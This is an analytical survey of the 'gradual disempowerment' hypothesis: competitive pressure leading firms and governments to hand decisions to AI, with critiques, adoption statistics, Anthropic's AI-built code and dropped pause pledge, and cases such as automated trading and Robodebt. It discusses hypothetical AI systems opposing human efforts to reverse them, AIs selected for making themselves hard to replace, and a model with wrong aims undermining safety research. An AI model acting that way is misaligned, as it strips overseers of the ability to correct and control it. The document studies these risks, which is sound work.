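Most of these premises concern power, meaning what people can withhold from an institution that ignores them. Premise 4 involves people's wishes because they express them by voting and buying, and premise 5 does because culture shapes what people want. But people could lose influence while wanting human control as much as ever, so polls showing that people want humans to decide are not evidence for or against the hypothesis.

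People's wishes could also change. If AI companions and AI-written news gradually persuaded people that AI should decide, institutions that delegated decisions to AI would be doing what most people wanted, and polls would show no gap between wishes and outcomes. Kulveit and colleagues accept that culture shapes preferences, and say this makes culture harder to analyse than the economy.

Premise 1 has some historical support. Workers receive about 60 per cent of American national income, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending, so strikes and boycotts can do economic damage. The historian Charles Tilly argued that states became more responsive to their citizens because they needed taxpayers, soldiers and educated workers. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and can more easily ignore their citizens. Norway stayed a democracy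 after it found oil, but it still taxes its citizens heavily and relies on their work, so it can't show what a state would do if it barely needed them.

The premise is harder to reconcile with how democracies treat pensioners. They spend heavily on pensioners, who do little paid work and no military service, which suggests that a vote can protect people who have little else to withhold. Defenders could answer that workers use their own leverage on pensioners' behalf because they expect to grow old. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, accepts the conclusion but doubts that the link between taxes and representation matters much. He thinks people's ability to rebel or stop working matters more.

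It is unclear how far AI has to replace people before they lose that ability. If AI did 95 per cent of a port's work and only people could do the rest, a strike by the remaining workers could still close the port, unless thousands of unemployed people could replace them. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. Good wages early on would therefore not show that workers would keep their leverage.

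Premise 3 also covers pressures other than the fear of losing to a rival. Firms can copy AI cheaply, while every new employee needs training. Minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes make people more expensive to employ, and few equivalent rules apply to software. Firms and students may also stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, which could leave too few experienced people even if AI turns out to be less capable than they hoped.

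Governments also have a motive to replace officials and soldiers with obedient AI, because people can refuse orders or build up power of their own. A ruler might want such AI even without a foreign rival, so a government that automates its police may not be responding to competitive pressure. The same change would weaken citizens under premise 4, because a government with automated surveillance could stop protests before they grew. Elections might continue, but voters would have only nominal control if politicians relied on AI to tell them which laws to pass and what existing laws meant.

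Premise 5 is the paper's response to the hope that one institution will correct another. Companies have used money to influence both law and culture, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Fixing the problem in one institution can also move it to another. If a state taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income, citizens can buy things again, but they depend on the state, which no longer needs their taxes. They would be safer if they owned shares in the AI companies, but only as long as the state protected their property.

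In a mild outcome, people would grow richer while controlling a shrinking share of the economy. In a severe one, AI-run businesses would outbid them for land and energy until they couldn't afford necessities. The severe outcome does not follow from the mild one, because it also requires that AI systems, or the few people who control them, spend their wealth on things that are useless to everyone else, and that no government stops them.

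### How the argument developed

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano described how ordinary incentives could lead to a slow catastrophe. Trial and error works best on goals that are easy to measure, and AI makes it far more powerful. A police force can measure reported crime more easily than crime itself, so an AI that improves the figures may suppress complaints. Christiano expected people to notice and correct such problems for a while, until the system became too complicated for them to understand. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he said humans couldn't then reverse the changes because almost all the "people" doing anything in the world, by which he meant mainly AI systems, would oppose it.

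Andrew Critch's argument centres on competition between firms. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he imagines software that manages companies better than managers do. Companies that adopt it make deals faster, and they increasingly trade with one another because dealing with slower firms wastes time. They eventually form a "production web" that needs nothing from humans. In several versions of the story, Critch changes whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first and whether banks keep up. The ending stays the same because he thinks that if one route to it were closed, competition would lead to it another way. The retellings clarify his claim but can't establish it, because he also chose the endings.

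Dan Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) considers competition among the AI systems themselves. As Kulveit and colleagues summarise it, the paper argues that evolutionary pressure tends to favour selfish species, probably including future AIs. Selection requires only that systems differ and that some kinds spread faster than others, so an AI that was good at making itself hard to replace might spread even if nobody wanted that trait. But people can direct selection, as breeders did when they made dogs friendlier than wolves, so the outcome depends on what the buyers and developers of AI choose to keep.

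Christiano's story describes what happens if developers fail to make AI that tries to do what its users intend. Kulveit and colleagues claim that people could lose control even if every AI system did what its user asked.

### The missing resistance

The Czech researcher Petr Jedlička objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) that such accounts leave out how society would respond. He examines the paper by Kulveit and colleagues and a similar account by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. He argues that both describe only feedback that increases the danger and omit negative feedback, in which a change provokes a response that reduces it, as when layoffs lead to protests and then to laws against layoffs.

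Jedlička traces this omission to technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. He prefers a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through. People also act on what they believe about a technology, which may differ from what it does. A false rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough customers believe it and withdraw their money. A prediction that AI will disempower people could instead alarm them into preventing it.

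Alarm matters politically once people organise, as they have against machines before. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička thinks today's displaced workers may be better able to resist, because many are highly skilled professionals. He imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on AI, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost jobs or autonomy to it. Kulveit and colleagues discuss such a conflict only briefly, and assume automated security forces would prevent a revolution.

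He also doubts that every country would follow the same path. Early decisions can be hard to reverse, such as the Gauge Act of 1846, which settled a dispute over the width of Britain's railway tracks. The European Union, China and the United States already regulate AI differently, and Europe's stronger protections for workers might reduce the harm from job losses. Psychological reactions to AI could also divide people. According to reactance theory, people try to regain a freedom they feel is being taken away, so they may defy an AI that supervises them. Others may grow attached to AI companions and defend them.

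Jedlička calls the largest possible reaction a "social singularity". A "technological singularity" usually means a point at which AI advances so far that it transforms society. In a social singularity, the expectation of that point transforms society first, and people's response may then slow, redirect or stop the technology.

Jedlička's complaint that these accounts treat people as passive is only partly fair, because they do include resistance. Kulveit and colleagues discuss boycotts, strikes and regulation at length, though mainly to explain why they would weaken. Christiano predicted populist movements for reform, which he expected to be poorly directed. In one of Critch's stories, people ask their governments to shut down the production web, but the governments find that they can't do so without a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. But none of these authors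 explains when resistance would succeed, and Jedlička's criticism is right on this point.

But resistance may fail, as it did when the Luddites tried to stop the power loom. Several of Jedlička's own mechanisms could entrench delegation. A bloc of AI-loyalists would defend it, early choices to delegate may be hard to reverse, and conflict between states could lead armies to delegate faster. Jedlička acknowledges that a suppressed revolt may strengthen those in power, and that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupts them. His paper therefore gives reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but not to think that humans are more likely to keep control.

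### Resistance in one country

Defenders of the hypothesis can accept that some countries will resist but argue that this is not enough. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries give up AI's economic benefits to keep people in control, the most powerful economies may be those whose people have lost the most influence. To prevent this, resistance would have to succeed in every major rival country, or the countries where it succeeded would have to impose their rules on the rest. Jedlička offers differences between countries as a reason to doubt the hypothesis, but on this argument they are part of the problem. In Critch's story, some countries attract automated firms with looser rules, while stricter countries relax theirs or lose importance.

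The strength of this reply depends on how much restraint costs, and especially on whether the cost grows. If keeping people in charge of important decisions made a country 5 per cent poorer than its rival, voters might well accept the loss, much as they accept the cost of safety rules. They might refuse a loss that kept growing. If restraint cut growth from 4 per cent a year to 2, a rival that started at the same size and kept growing at 4 per cent would have an economy twice as large within 36 years.

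Even then, a country can fall behind without losing the power to govern itself. Many small countries keep laws that larger ones lack. A rival's greater wealth becomes dangerous if it brings military superiority or draws away investors and skilled workers. Countries with large markets can also make foreign firms follow some rules as a condition of selling there. A government could require that a person approve these firms' decisions about its citizens, but it would have much less influence over how the firms designed products or managed staff abroad.

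In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) argues that institutions lose the ability to challenge AI decisions as they stop making decisions themselves. In this account, governments concentrate on visible crises, experts who plan for the long term leave, and nobody remains who could rebuild their knowledge. If so, a late revolt might win an election but lack competent staff to run the state. In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity declines beyond recovery in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 if people gain formal ways to contest decisions and governments give more weight to high-impact problems. Those figures follow from the simulation's assumptions, not from any institution's records, so they are weak evidence of how long real governments have.

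### Would obedient AI keep people in control?

People who want to stay in control could tell their AI systems to help them. In the comments on Christiano's essay, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI (AI that tries to do what they want) would immediately use it to improve alignment further and to reverse much of the manipulation they already face. He expected societies to end up either largely in control or with almost no control. Christiano thought that developers would most likely solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

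This is a good objection to a scenario in which AI deceives its owners, but a weaker one to the argument from competitive pressure. In the first hiring game, an AI adviser that faithfully served either firm would recommend delegation, so both firms would follow honest advice and end up worse off. Similarly, a board whose AI chief executive always obeyed it might require the AI to consult it every week, then drop the rule because rivals were closing deals in hours.

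Mowshowitz thinks Kulveit and colleagues should have added a seventh claim, that people will deliberately set up AI systems to act without an owner's control because systems that have to wait for instructions will lose to those that don't. The economist Tyler Cowen doubted that AIs would cooperate against people and expected them to keep one another in check. Mowshowitz replies that the argument doesn't require such cooperation, and that rivalry among AIs would make human control harder to keep. He says that checks and balances among humans do not protect monkeys. But people would start out owning AIs and writing their instructions, advantages that monkeys never had over humans.

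Ownership could preserve more influence than Mowshowitz allows. A shareholder who no longer makes decisions about her company can still spend its dividends as she likes, provided that the AI keeps paying them. That would not help people who own little, and an AI that obeyed executives perfectly need not carry out the wishes of employees or applicants. Owners have also lost power before. Kulveit and colleagues mention the English landed aristocracy, which was rich when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs.

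AI could also help rivals cooperate. Two firms that wanted to keep people in charge could use AI to draft an agreement and check that both were following it, which might remove the secrecy that makes such agreements fragile. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose AI delegates that would represent people's interests fast enough to keep up with competition. Mowshowitz grants that asking an aligned AI to solve the whole problem could work, but he would not want to rely on it. His main worry is that people may take irreversible steps, such as releasing powerful systems to everyone, before they ask the AI for a solution.

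### Would the need for reliability slow delegation?

Competition can also discourage firms from delegating to AI that makes mistakes. Critch notes that competition works differently across industries, and that firms in some industries have competed to raise their standards. An airline with a reputation for crashes loses passengers. If software failures cost a firm enough customers, delegating alone becomes a bad choice, as in the second hiring game.

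Suppose that delegating a decision saves a firm $10, that each mistake costs it $1,000 and that its staff make mistakes 1 per cent of the time. The firm gains by delegating once the AI's error rate falls below 2 per cent, because the saving then exceeds the cost of the extra mistakes. The firm therefore has reason to wait while the AI is too unreliable, but not until it is as accurate as a person. If nine-tenths of the harm falls on other people, a mistake costs the firm only $100, and it gains by delegating at any error rate below 11 per cent.

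This restraint on delegation is therefore stronger in aviation, where a crash can ruin the airline too, than in hiring, where a wrongly rejected applicant bears most of the loss. It weakens everywhere as AI improves, and the same pressure could eventually favor delegation. Once AI diagnoses illness more accurately than doctors, a hospital that insists on human judgment may lose patients to hospitals that use AI.

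A firm's own care also does little to prevent failures that strike many firms at once. Christiano worried that societies would come to depend on so many automated systems that they could not recover if a war or natural disaster made the systems fail together. No single firm would bear the full cost of such a failure, so none would spend enough to prevent it. He added that people who were good at fixing small failures might see no medium-sized ones to warn them of a larger one. This lack of warning also matters for Jedlička's argument, because a public that never sees AI fail badly has less reason to organise against it.

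### What would count against each side

The disempowerment hypothesis is hard to test early because Kulveit and colleagues expect the first stages to look like success, with rapid growth, less crime and better public services. Prosperity and regular elections would therefore not refute it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring, among other things, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. These figures would measure delegation but not necessarily a loss of influence, since a company could delegate nine-tenths of its decisions to AI and still change course whenever its customers complained.

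A better test is whether institutions still respond to people they no longer need. If a state drew most of its revenue from AI companies, used AI for most of its administration and still changed unpopular policies over several elections, premises 1 and 4 would look doubtful. Premise 3 would also look doubtful if a large economy kept people making decisions for a decade or two without falling behind its rivals. The claim that the process is irreversible would be weakened if firms or agencies took important decisions back from AI and suffered no lasting loss.

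Jedlička's critique would be weaker if large movements won strict laws and delegation still continued at the same pace, either because firms left people with only nominal control or because governments repealed the laws to keep up with rivals. A few such cases would not refute it, since he claims only that many paths are possible. He also concedes that he has not specified when each mechanism becomes decisive, and until someone does, almost any course of events will fit his account.

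The other two objections are easier to test. If owners of reliably obedient AI said they wanted to review its decisions but stopped when their competitors stopped, alignment would not be enough to preserve control. The reliability objection would fail in any industry where firms handed decisions to software that made more mistakes than their staff and kept their customers anyway.

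## What firms have handed to AI, and under what pressure

Adoption figures are a poor measure of delegation, because a firm can use AI in every department and still leave every decision to its staff. Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) reports a survey of 2,700 business decision-makers in 28 countries, which the software company SAS commissioned. Nearly 90 per cent said that AI agents play some decision-making role in their organisations, while 66 per cent said they trust such agents. More than a fifth must therefore have reported that agents play such a role without saying they trust them. But "some role" could mean anything from suggesting a delivery date to turning down loans.

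These respondents' most common reason for overruling an AI was that it hadn't explained its answer well enough. They cited this more than twice as often as a wrong answer. Managers who reject output they can't follow have some real control, at least over the cases they look at. They might overrule AI less once its explanations become more fluent, even if its answers don't improve.

*The 2026 AI Engineering Report* (Amplify Partners, 2026) draws on the 2026 AI Engineering Survey of more than 1,000 engineers building with AI, many of them founders. Among teams that use agents, about nine in ten now let them write data, meaning change records as well as read them, up from 52 per cent a year earlier. Notion (2026), a workplace-software company that co-sponsored the survey, reports that 65 per cent of teams using agents let them write data only with a human in the loop, 25 per cent give them full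 autonomy and 10 per cent let them only read.

Even among people who build AI products, teams that require approval outnumber those that don't by more than two to one. Other surveys show similar caution. *85% Reject an AI Boss* (Meyers, 2026) cites a poll by the programming website Stack Overflow of 1,100 developers and other professionals, in which 63 per cent rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot. *‘But is that real work?’* (Kulp, 2025) describes a survey of more than 600 technology leaders, in which only 6 per cent fully trusted agents to run essential business processes from start to finish and another 43 per cent trusted them only with routine tasks. Yet 86 per cent planned to invest more in agents over the next two years.

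Almost all these figures come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. Notion sells software with AI agents in it, and Amplify Partners invests in start-ups. Workato, which ran the survey of technology leaders with Harvard Business Review, sells tools for coordinating agents, and Kulp points out that Workato has an interest in presenting coordination as the solution. These interests favour different answers, because companies that sell agents gain when everyone else seems to be using them, and those that sell ways to manage agents gain when everyone seems worried.

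Executives expect to hand over more to AI. Meyers reports an August 2026 Deloitte survey of 501 American business and technology leaders, in which 61 per cent said that most of their agents would be largely autonomous within four years, with people mainly overseeing them. In addition, 75 per cent said that people working with agents create more value than agents alone, and 70 per cent said their organisations could not yet adequately trust and govern agents. At least 31 per cent must therefore expect largely autonomous agents even though their organisations cannot yet adequately trust and govern them, though they may expect to solve that problem within the four years.

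### What agents do in practice

Records of what agents do would be better evidence than executives' answers, but AI companies hold most of these records. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, analysed nearly a million actions that agents took through its API, which other firms use to build Claude into their own software. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 73 per cent of these actions had a human in the loop in some way. About 8,000 of the actions, or 0.8 per cent, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

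People had some part in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67 per cent of those on the most complex. The decisions that a manager would find hardest to review later may therefore also be the ones most likely to have been made without a human check.

More experienced users also gave agents more freedom. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, let it act without approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They had moved from approving actions in advance to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the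 agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

This change could have happened without competitive pressure. A programmer who has watched an agent do something correctly 500 times may start letting it do so without approval because approving it each time is tedious. The longest stretches of unsupervised work also grew smoothly instead of jumping whenever Anthropic released a better model, so users were probably responding to more than greater ability.

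These records cover only one company's products, and software engineering accounts for almost half the API actions. Claude classified the actions without data on whether a customer's staff reviewed the results later, so some that looked autonomous may have been reviewed. In others that counted as having a human in the loop, that person may have clicked "approve" without reading. The data end in early 2026, and several models have been released since then.

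### Fear of rivals and the wish to save money

Competitive pressure explains a firm's decision to delegate to AI only if the firm would have kept people deciding as long as its rivals did too. A firm that uses software to process invoices because it costs less than paying clerks would do so even without competitors. Most business surveys list the benefits of AI and the obstacles to using it, which cannot show whether firms delegated to save money or to keep up with rivals.

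In a 2025 IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives, 64 per cent said that the risk of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood their value. This suggests that saving money was not their only motive, since they would then have wanted to know the savings first. However, IBM sells AI to such executives, and a firm can buy a system without letting it make decisions.

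Bosses may also fear their own boards. In another 2025 survey, for the AI company Dataiku, 74 per cent of about 500 chief executives said they could lose their jobs within two years if they did not deliver measurable gains from AI. Investors can apply that pressure even when a firm's competitors are not adopting AI. The pressure is a little like the bonus in the two-firm example of strategic delegation, because it gives managers a reason to adopt AI beyond AI's benefit to the firm.

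Some executives have turned these fears into orders. In April 2025, Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told staff that using AI was now a basic expectation and would count in performance reviews. He warned of stagnation and required teams that wanted to hire to show first why AI could not do the work. Later that month Luis von Ahn, head of the language-learning company Duolingo, told employees that the company would rather move urgently and accept small losses of quality than move slowly and miss its chance. Both memos fit competitive pressure better than a wish to cut costs, although executives may also exaggerate a threat to get staff to accept change. Such orders help explain why 31 per cent of employed Americans in the Rutgers survey said their job required them to use AI.

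The evidence that competition made firms adopt an older technology, computers, is stronger. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Mirko Draca and John Van Reenen studied European firms as Chinese imports grew. Firms that faced more of this competition increased their use of computers and patented more, including where the competition grew because Europe had lifted import quotas. Those firms had not chosen to lose the quotas' protection, so the link is unlikely to arise merely because ambitious firms both enter tough markets and buy computers. A similar study of AI would need an event that exposed certain firms to rivals and spared others, and a record of who made each decision before and after.

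Cost can slow delegation as well. In the AI Engineering Survey, 40 per cent of respondents said cost regularly shaped how ambitiously they used AI. Of all respondents, 97 per cent saw benefits for their organisation, and 93 per cent also saw harms, most often a loss of deep technical skill. A team that keeps using AI despite such a loss might be trapped, or it might have decided that shipping products faster is worth the loss.

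### How people left the trading floor

Share trading has already gone through the whole process. Under intense competition, software took over decisions that people used to make, although most of that software was much simpler than modern AI.

In January 2005, the New York Stock Exchange still relied on people to handle many orders. It took about ten seconds on average to fill a small order and handled 79 per cent of trading in the shares listed there. Electronic exchanges were much faster. New American rules then required markets to respect the best price available elsewhere, but only if traders could get it immediately and automatically. Traders could therefore bypass an exchange where a person had to respond. By October 2009, the New York Stock Exchange had cut its average time to 0.7 seconds, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), but its share of trading had fallen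 to 25 per cent.

Trading firms then competed to make their machines faster. Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim studied brief mismatches between the prices of two investments that track the same index of American shares, one traded in Chicago and the other in New York. A typical mismatch lasted 97 thousandths of a second in 2005 and 7 thousandths in 2011, but the profit from each one hardly changed. Firms had spent heavily on faster equipment, including a cable between the two cities for about $300 million, to compete for roughly the same profits. Budish and colleagues describe this competition as a prisoner's dilemma.

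No one can approve a trade in 7 thousandths of a second, so a firm that insisted on human approval would have had to leave this business. Ordinary investors, though, mostly gained from automated trading, because it made buying and selling shares cheaper. The race could therefore hurt the trading firms that had to join it and still benefit their customers, as in the pricing experiment where competition lowered the firms' profits.

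The dangers of automated trading became clear at 2.32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, when an investment firm used a program to start selling 75,000 futures contracts that tracked the American stock market, worth about $4.1 billion. According to a joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. Other firms' programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. That raised the volume, so the first program sold even faster, and it finished in 20 minutes. The same firm had sold a similar number of contracts earlier that year, using both people and programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 had taken more than five hours to sell.

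The Dow Jones index fell almost 1,000 points, about 9 per cent, and recovered most of the loss within minutes. Some shares briefly traded at a penny and others at $100,000. The fall in the futures market stopped after the Chicago exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. The causes are still in dispute. American prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing deceptive orders that contributed to the crash, and he pleaded guilty to fraud and market manipulation. But the event showed that programs can together produce a result that none of their owners wanted, before anyone understands what is happening.

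Regulators responded within weeks, and exchanges began to pause trading in large companies' shares if the price moved 10 per cent in five minutes. From 2013, exchanges also blocked trades outside a band around the recent price. In November 2010, the SEC required brokers to check orders automatically against risk limits before sending them to an exchange. Knight Capital, a trading firm, still lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes in August 2012 because of faulty software, and the SEC fined it $12 million for having inadequate controls. Since 2018, European law has required firms that use trading algorithms to be able to cancel all their orders at once.

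Under these rules, people set limits beforehand rather than controlling each trade, and a pause gives them time to look at what is happening. Baum and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement for AI agents. The trading rules were possible partly because exchanges record every trade and can impose the same pause on every firm, so no firm loses business to a rival by obeying. Employers who screen applicants have no such exchange, and nobody can pause hiring across an industry when the software begins to reject unusual numbers of people.

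### Firms that brought people back

Several firms have brought people back into customer service, where a delay of a few milliseconds doesn't lose a sale. The Swedish payments company Klarna announced in early 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time staff. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human, although AI kept handling much of the work.

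In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia planned to cut 45 customer-service jobs, saying that a new voice bot had reduced the number of calls. The employees' union said that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime to cope. It took the dispute to the national workplace tribunal. The next month, the bank apologised, admitted that it had misjudged how many people it needed and let the workers stay.

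McDonald's stopped a trial of automated ordering at more than 100 American drive-throughs in 2024, after customers shared videos of it getting orders badly wrong. The company still expected to use voice ordering eventually.

These reversals count against the claim that delegation can't be undone, and they fit the second hiring game, in which a firm that delegates alone does worse. But the firms brought people back because the software performed badly or because staff could prove that the work was still there, not because they had decided people should be in charge. Better software would remove the first reason. Customers also notice a wrong order at once and can complain or go elsewhere, whereas a rejected job applicant seldom learns what went wrong. Reversals are also more likely to make the news than continued delegation, so a few famous cases can't show how common they are.

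### Companies that delegate the building of AI

AI companies have the most capable systems and staff who know more than almost anyone about the risks, and they are giving AI a growing part in making its successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company delegates an increasing share of AI development to AI because this speeds up its work. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. The figure for September was over 90 per cent, according to documents that Anthropic filed in October before selling shares to the public, as covered in LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026).

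The State of AI, an industry website, notes in its account of Anthropic's June report that people still direct and review Claude's coding work, and that Claude falls well short at choosing goals. But reviewing has become much harder. A Chinese news brief, 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), reports from the filing that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. At that rate, someone who spent 20 minutes a day reading a colleague's code in 2024 would now need 15 hours to read it at the same speed.

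Anthropic estimates that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from zero in February. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, explains that this means Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. People and Claude collaborate on about 90 per cent of the work, with around 30,000 agents doing research and engineering. Staff can't watch that many agents individually, so much of the supervision has to be automated.

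In its filing, Anthropic warns that Claude increasingly performs the company's research, "including our safety research", and that a model with the wrong aims could undermine that work (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). *Anthropic警示* (IT之家, 2026) reports that the company admitted in the amended filing that it had in the past failed to notice promptly when its research sped up sharply. In a further amendment on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold in its own safety policy that concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI improves. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), it based this conclusion on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what current models had done.

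### The pledge to pause

In its 2023 safety policy, Anthropic committed to pause development if its models reached a dangerous level of ability before it had adequate safeguards, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The commitment covered all its development, whether people or AI did the research. Anthropic dropped it in February 2026.

Anthropic says in its new policy, quoted by PC Gamer, that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that promises to act alone made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Companies rarely say so plainly that rivals made them abandon a restraint.

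Anthropic (2026) also gives two reasons besides competition. It says its tests often couldn't determine whether a model had passed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. It also says some of the safeguards it might need later could be beyond any single company. According to a RAND report it cites, for example, nobody can yet protect a model against the most capable state hackers. A company without rivals would have faced both problems, though it could have taken more time to solve them.

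Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word, and that some now consider all AI companies' safety commitments worthless. They ask why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't. Anthropic answers that it always meant to revise the policy as AI developed. It also replaced the pledge with public goals, regular risk reports and, in some cases, outside reviewers. But a company that can rewrite its promise before keeping it requires a sacrifice gives its rivals little to rely on, which in an assurance problem makes them less likely to hold back too.

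Rivals sometimes copy restraint too, at least while it requires little sacrifice. The original policy had some success in encouraging this, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its publication.

It is hard to judge how much pressure Anthropic was under. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve itself. He also calculates that it is profitable and still holds $131 billion of the $141 billion it has raised, so it could survive a bad year. Its founders will keep control after it sells shares, which limits what impatient investors can force on them. However, it has committed to spending about $800 billion on computing power, and a company that falls behind may struggle to pay for that. Anthropic has accepted some losses on principle, as in its dispute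 with the Pentagon, so its leaders have room to choose.

Some AI companies say they would slow down if others did. In June, Anthropic called for the world to keep open the option of a pause, provided that leading companies in several countries stopped together and could verify that they had. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow down. Huamani reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the idea, while President Trump and other technology leaders opposed it. These statements don't establish which game the companies are playing, because companies in a prisoner's dilemma would also welcome an enforced pause. A company that wanted to look responsible without losing ground might also say the same things. How the companies responded if their rivals verifiably slowed down would be better evidence.

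IT之家 reports that Anthropic does not intend to let Claude design new frontier models without effective human supervision, even if that becomes possible, and is considering a policy change to keep people in control. Such a rule would put Anthropic at a greater disadvantage each year if rivals let their own AI work unsupervised. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that Anthropic will regularly publish its measures of how much work Claude leads, which should show whether the human share keeps shrinking. Outsiders would also need to know how often staff reject Claude's proposals, and how long they spend reviewing them first, to tell whether the supervision is real.

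## What government agencies have handed to automated systems

Government agencies have handed many decisions to software, and something other than competition must be pushing them to do so. A person who applies for a disability pension can't take her claim to a rival pensions office, so an agency that decides slowly doesn't lose customers to a faster one.

One reason agencies delegate to AI is a lack of staff. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports on an October 2026 conference. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, said there that a human in the loop was "untenable" in government because "we just don't have the resources anymore". He wanted AI agents to do the work and report back, with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring. The pressure he described can exist without competition from a rival. Ajay Phogat, an adviser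 at US Customs and Border Protection, favoured keeping humans in the loop. Both men were giving their own views.

Backlogs and political promises add to the pressure. A minister who has promised to cut waste or catch cheats needs results before the next election, and software can search a million files in that time. Governments also compare themselves with one another. The United Nations has ranked their online services for more than twenty years, though a low rank embarrasses a government without threatening its finances.

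A government can remove these pressures by itself, for example by restoring staff it has cut, whereas neither firm in the first hiring game could reach the better outcome alone. Voters should therefore find it easier to stop delegation in an agency than in a market. But an agency loses little when its software is wrong, because claimants can't leave. Klarna brought people back partly because its customers could take their business elsewhere.

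### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services used to check benefit payments by comparing recipients' declared income with tax records. When the figures differed widely, a compliance officer read the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked employers what they had paid and when. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year. In 2015, the government approved a plan to review 866,857 possible overpayments, which would have taken 43 years at that pace. It expected the package that included this plan to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from these reviews. The figures come from the official inquiry, a royal commission, whose overview appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

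The scheme, later called Robodebt, worked in four steps:

1. Software compared the pay that an employer had reported to the tax office with what the recipient had declared.
2. If the figures differed, the department wrote to the recipient and asked for an explanation online.
3. If the recipient didn't reply, or simply confirmed the employer's total, the software spread that total evenly over the period of employment, which was often recorded as a full year.
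4. If the resulting average was too high for the benefit paid in any fortnight, the software recorded a debt, and the department began to recover it.

Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her pay averaged A$1,000 a fortnight over the year. The software would apply that average to every fortnight she was out of work and calculate that she owed money. Australian law based benefits on what people actually earned in each fortnight, so she would owe nothing.

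Officials had early evidence of the problem. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), an internal analysis in 2014 found that just over 95 per cent of debts calculated by averaging differed from those staff calculated by hand. About 60 per cent of people in a 2015 pilot did not respond, so averaging was bound to decide a large share of cases. The department running the scheme still went ahead, and it left the compliance team's telephone number off its letters to make people respond online, because the savings depended on keeping staff out of the process.

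Staff who remained had little power to correct it. In early 2016, the compliance officer Colleen Taylor complained that staff were "being asked to ignore evidence that no debt exists" (Macdonald, 2023, *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*). A Senate committee report, reproduced on the law blog barnoldlaw (2022), describes a client with a brain injury whose case staff could not remove from the automated process.

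In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet didn't mention averaging and said that the method of assessing income would not change. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had intentionally misled Social Services staff while the proposal was being prepared, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, in 2017. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct, including Scott Morrison, the minister who put the plan to Cabinet.

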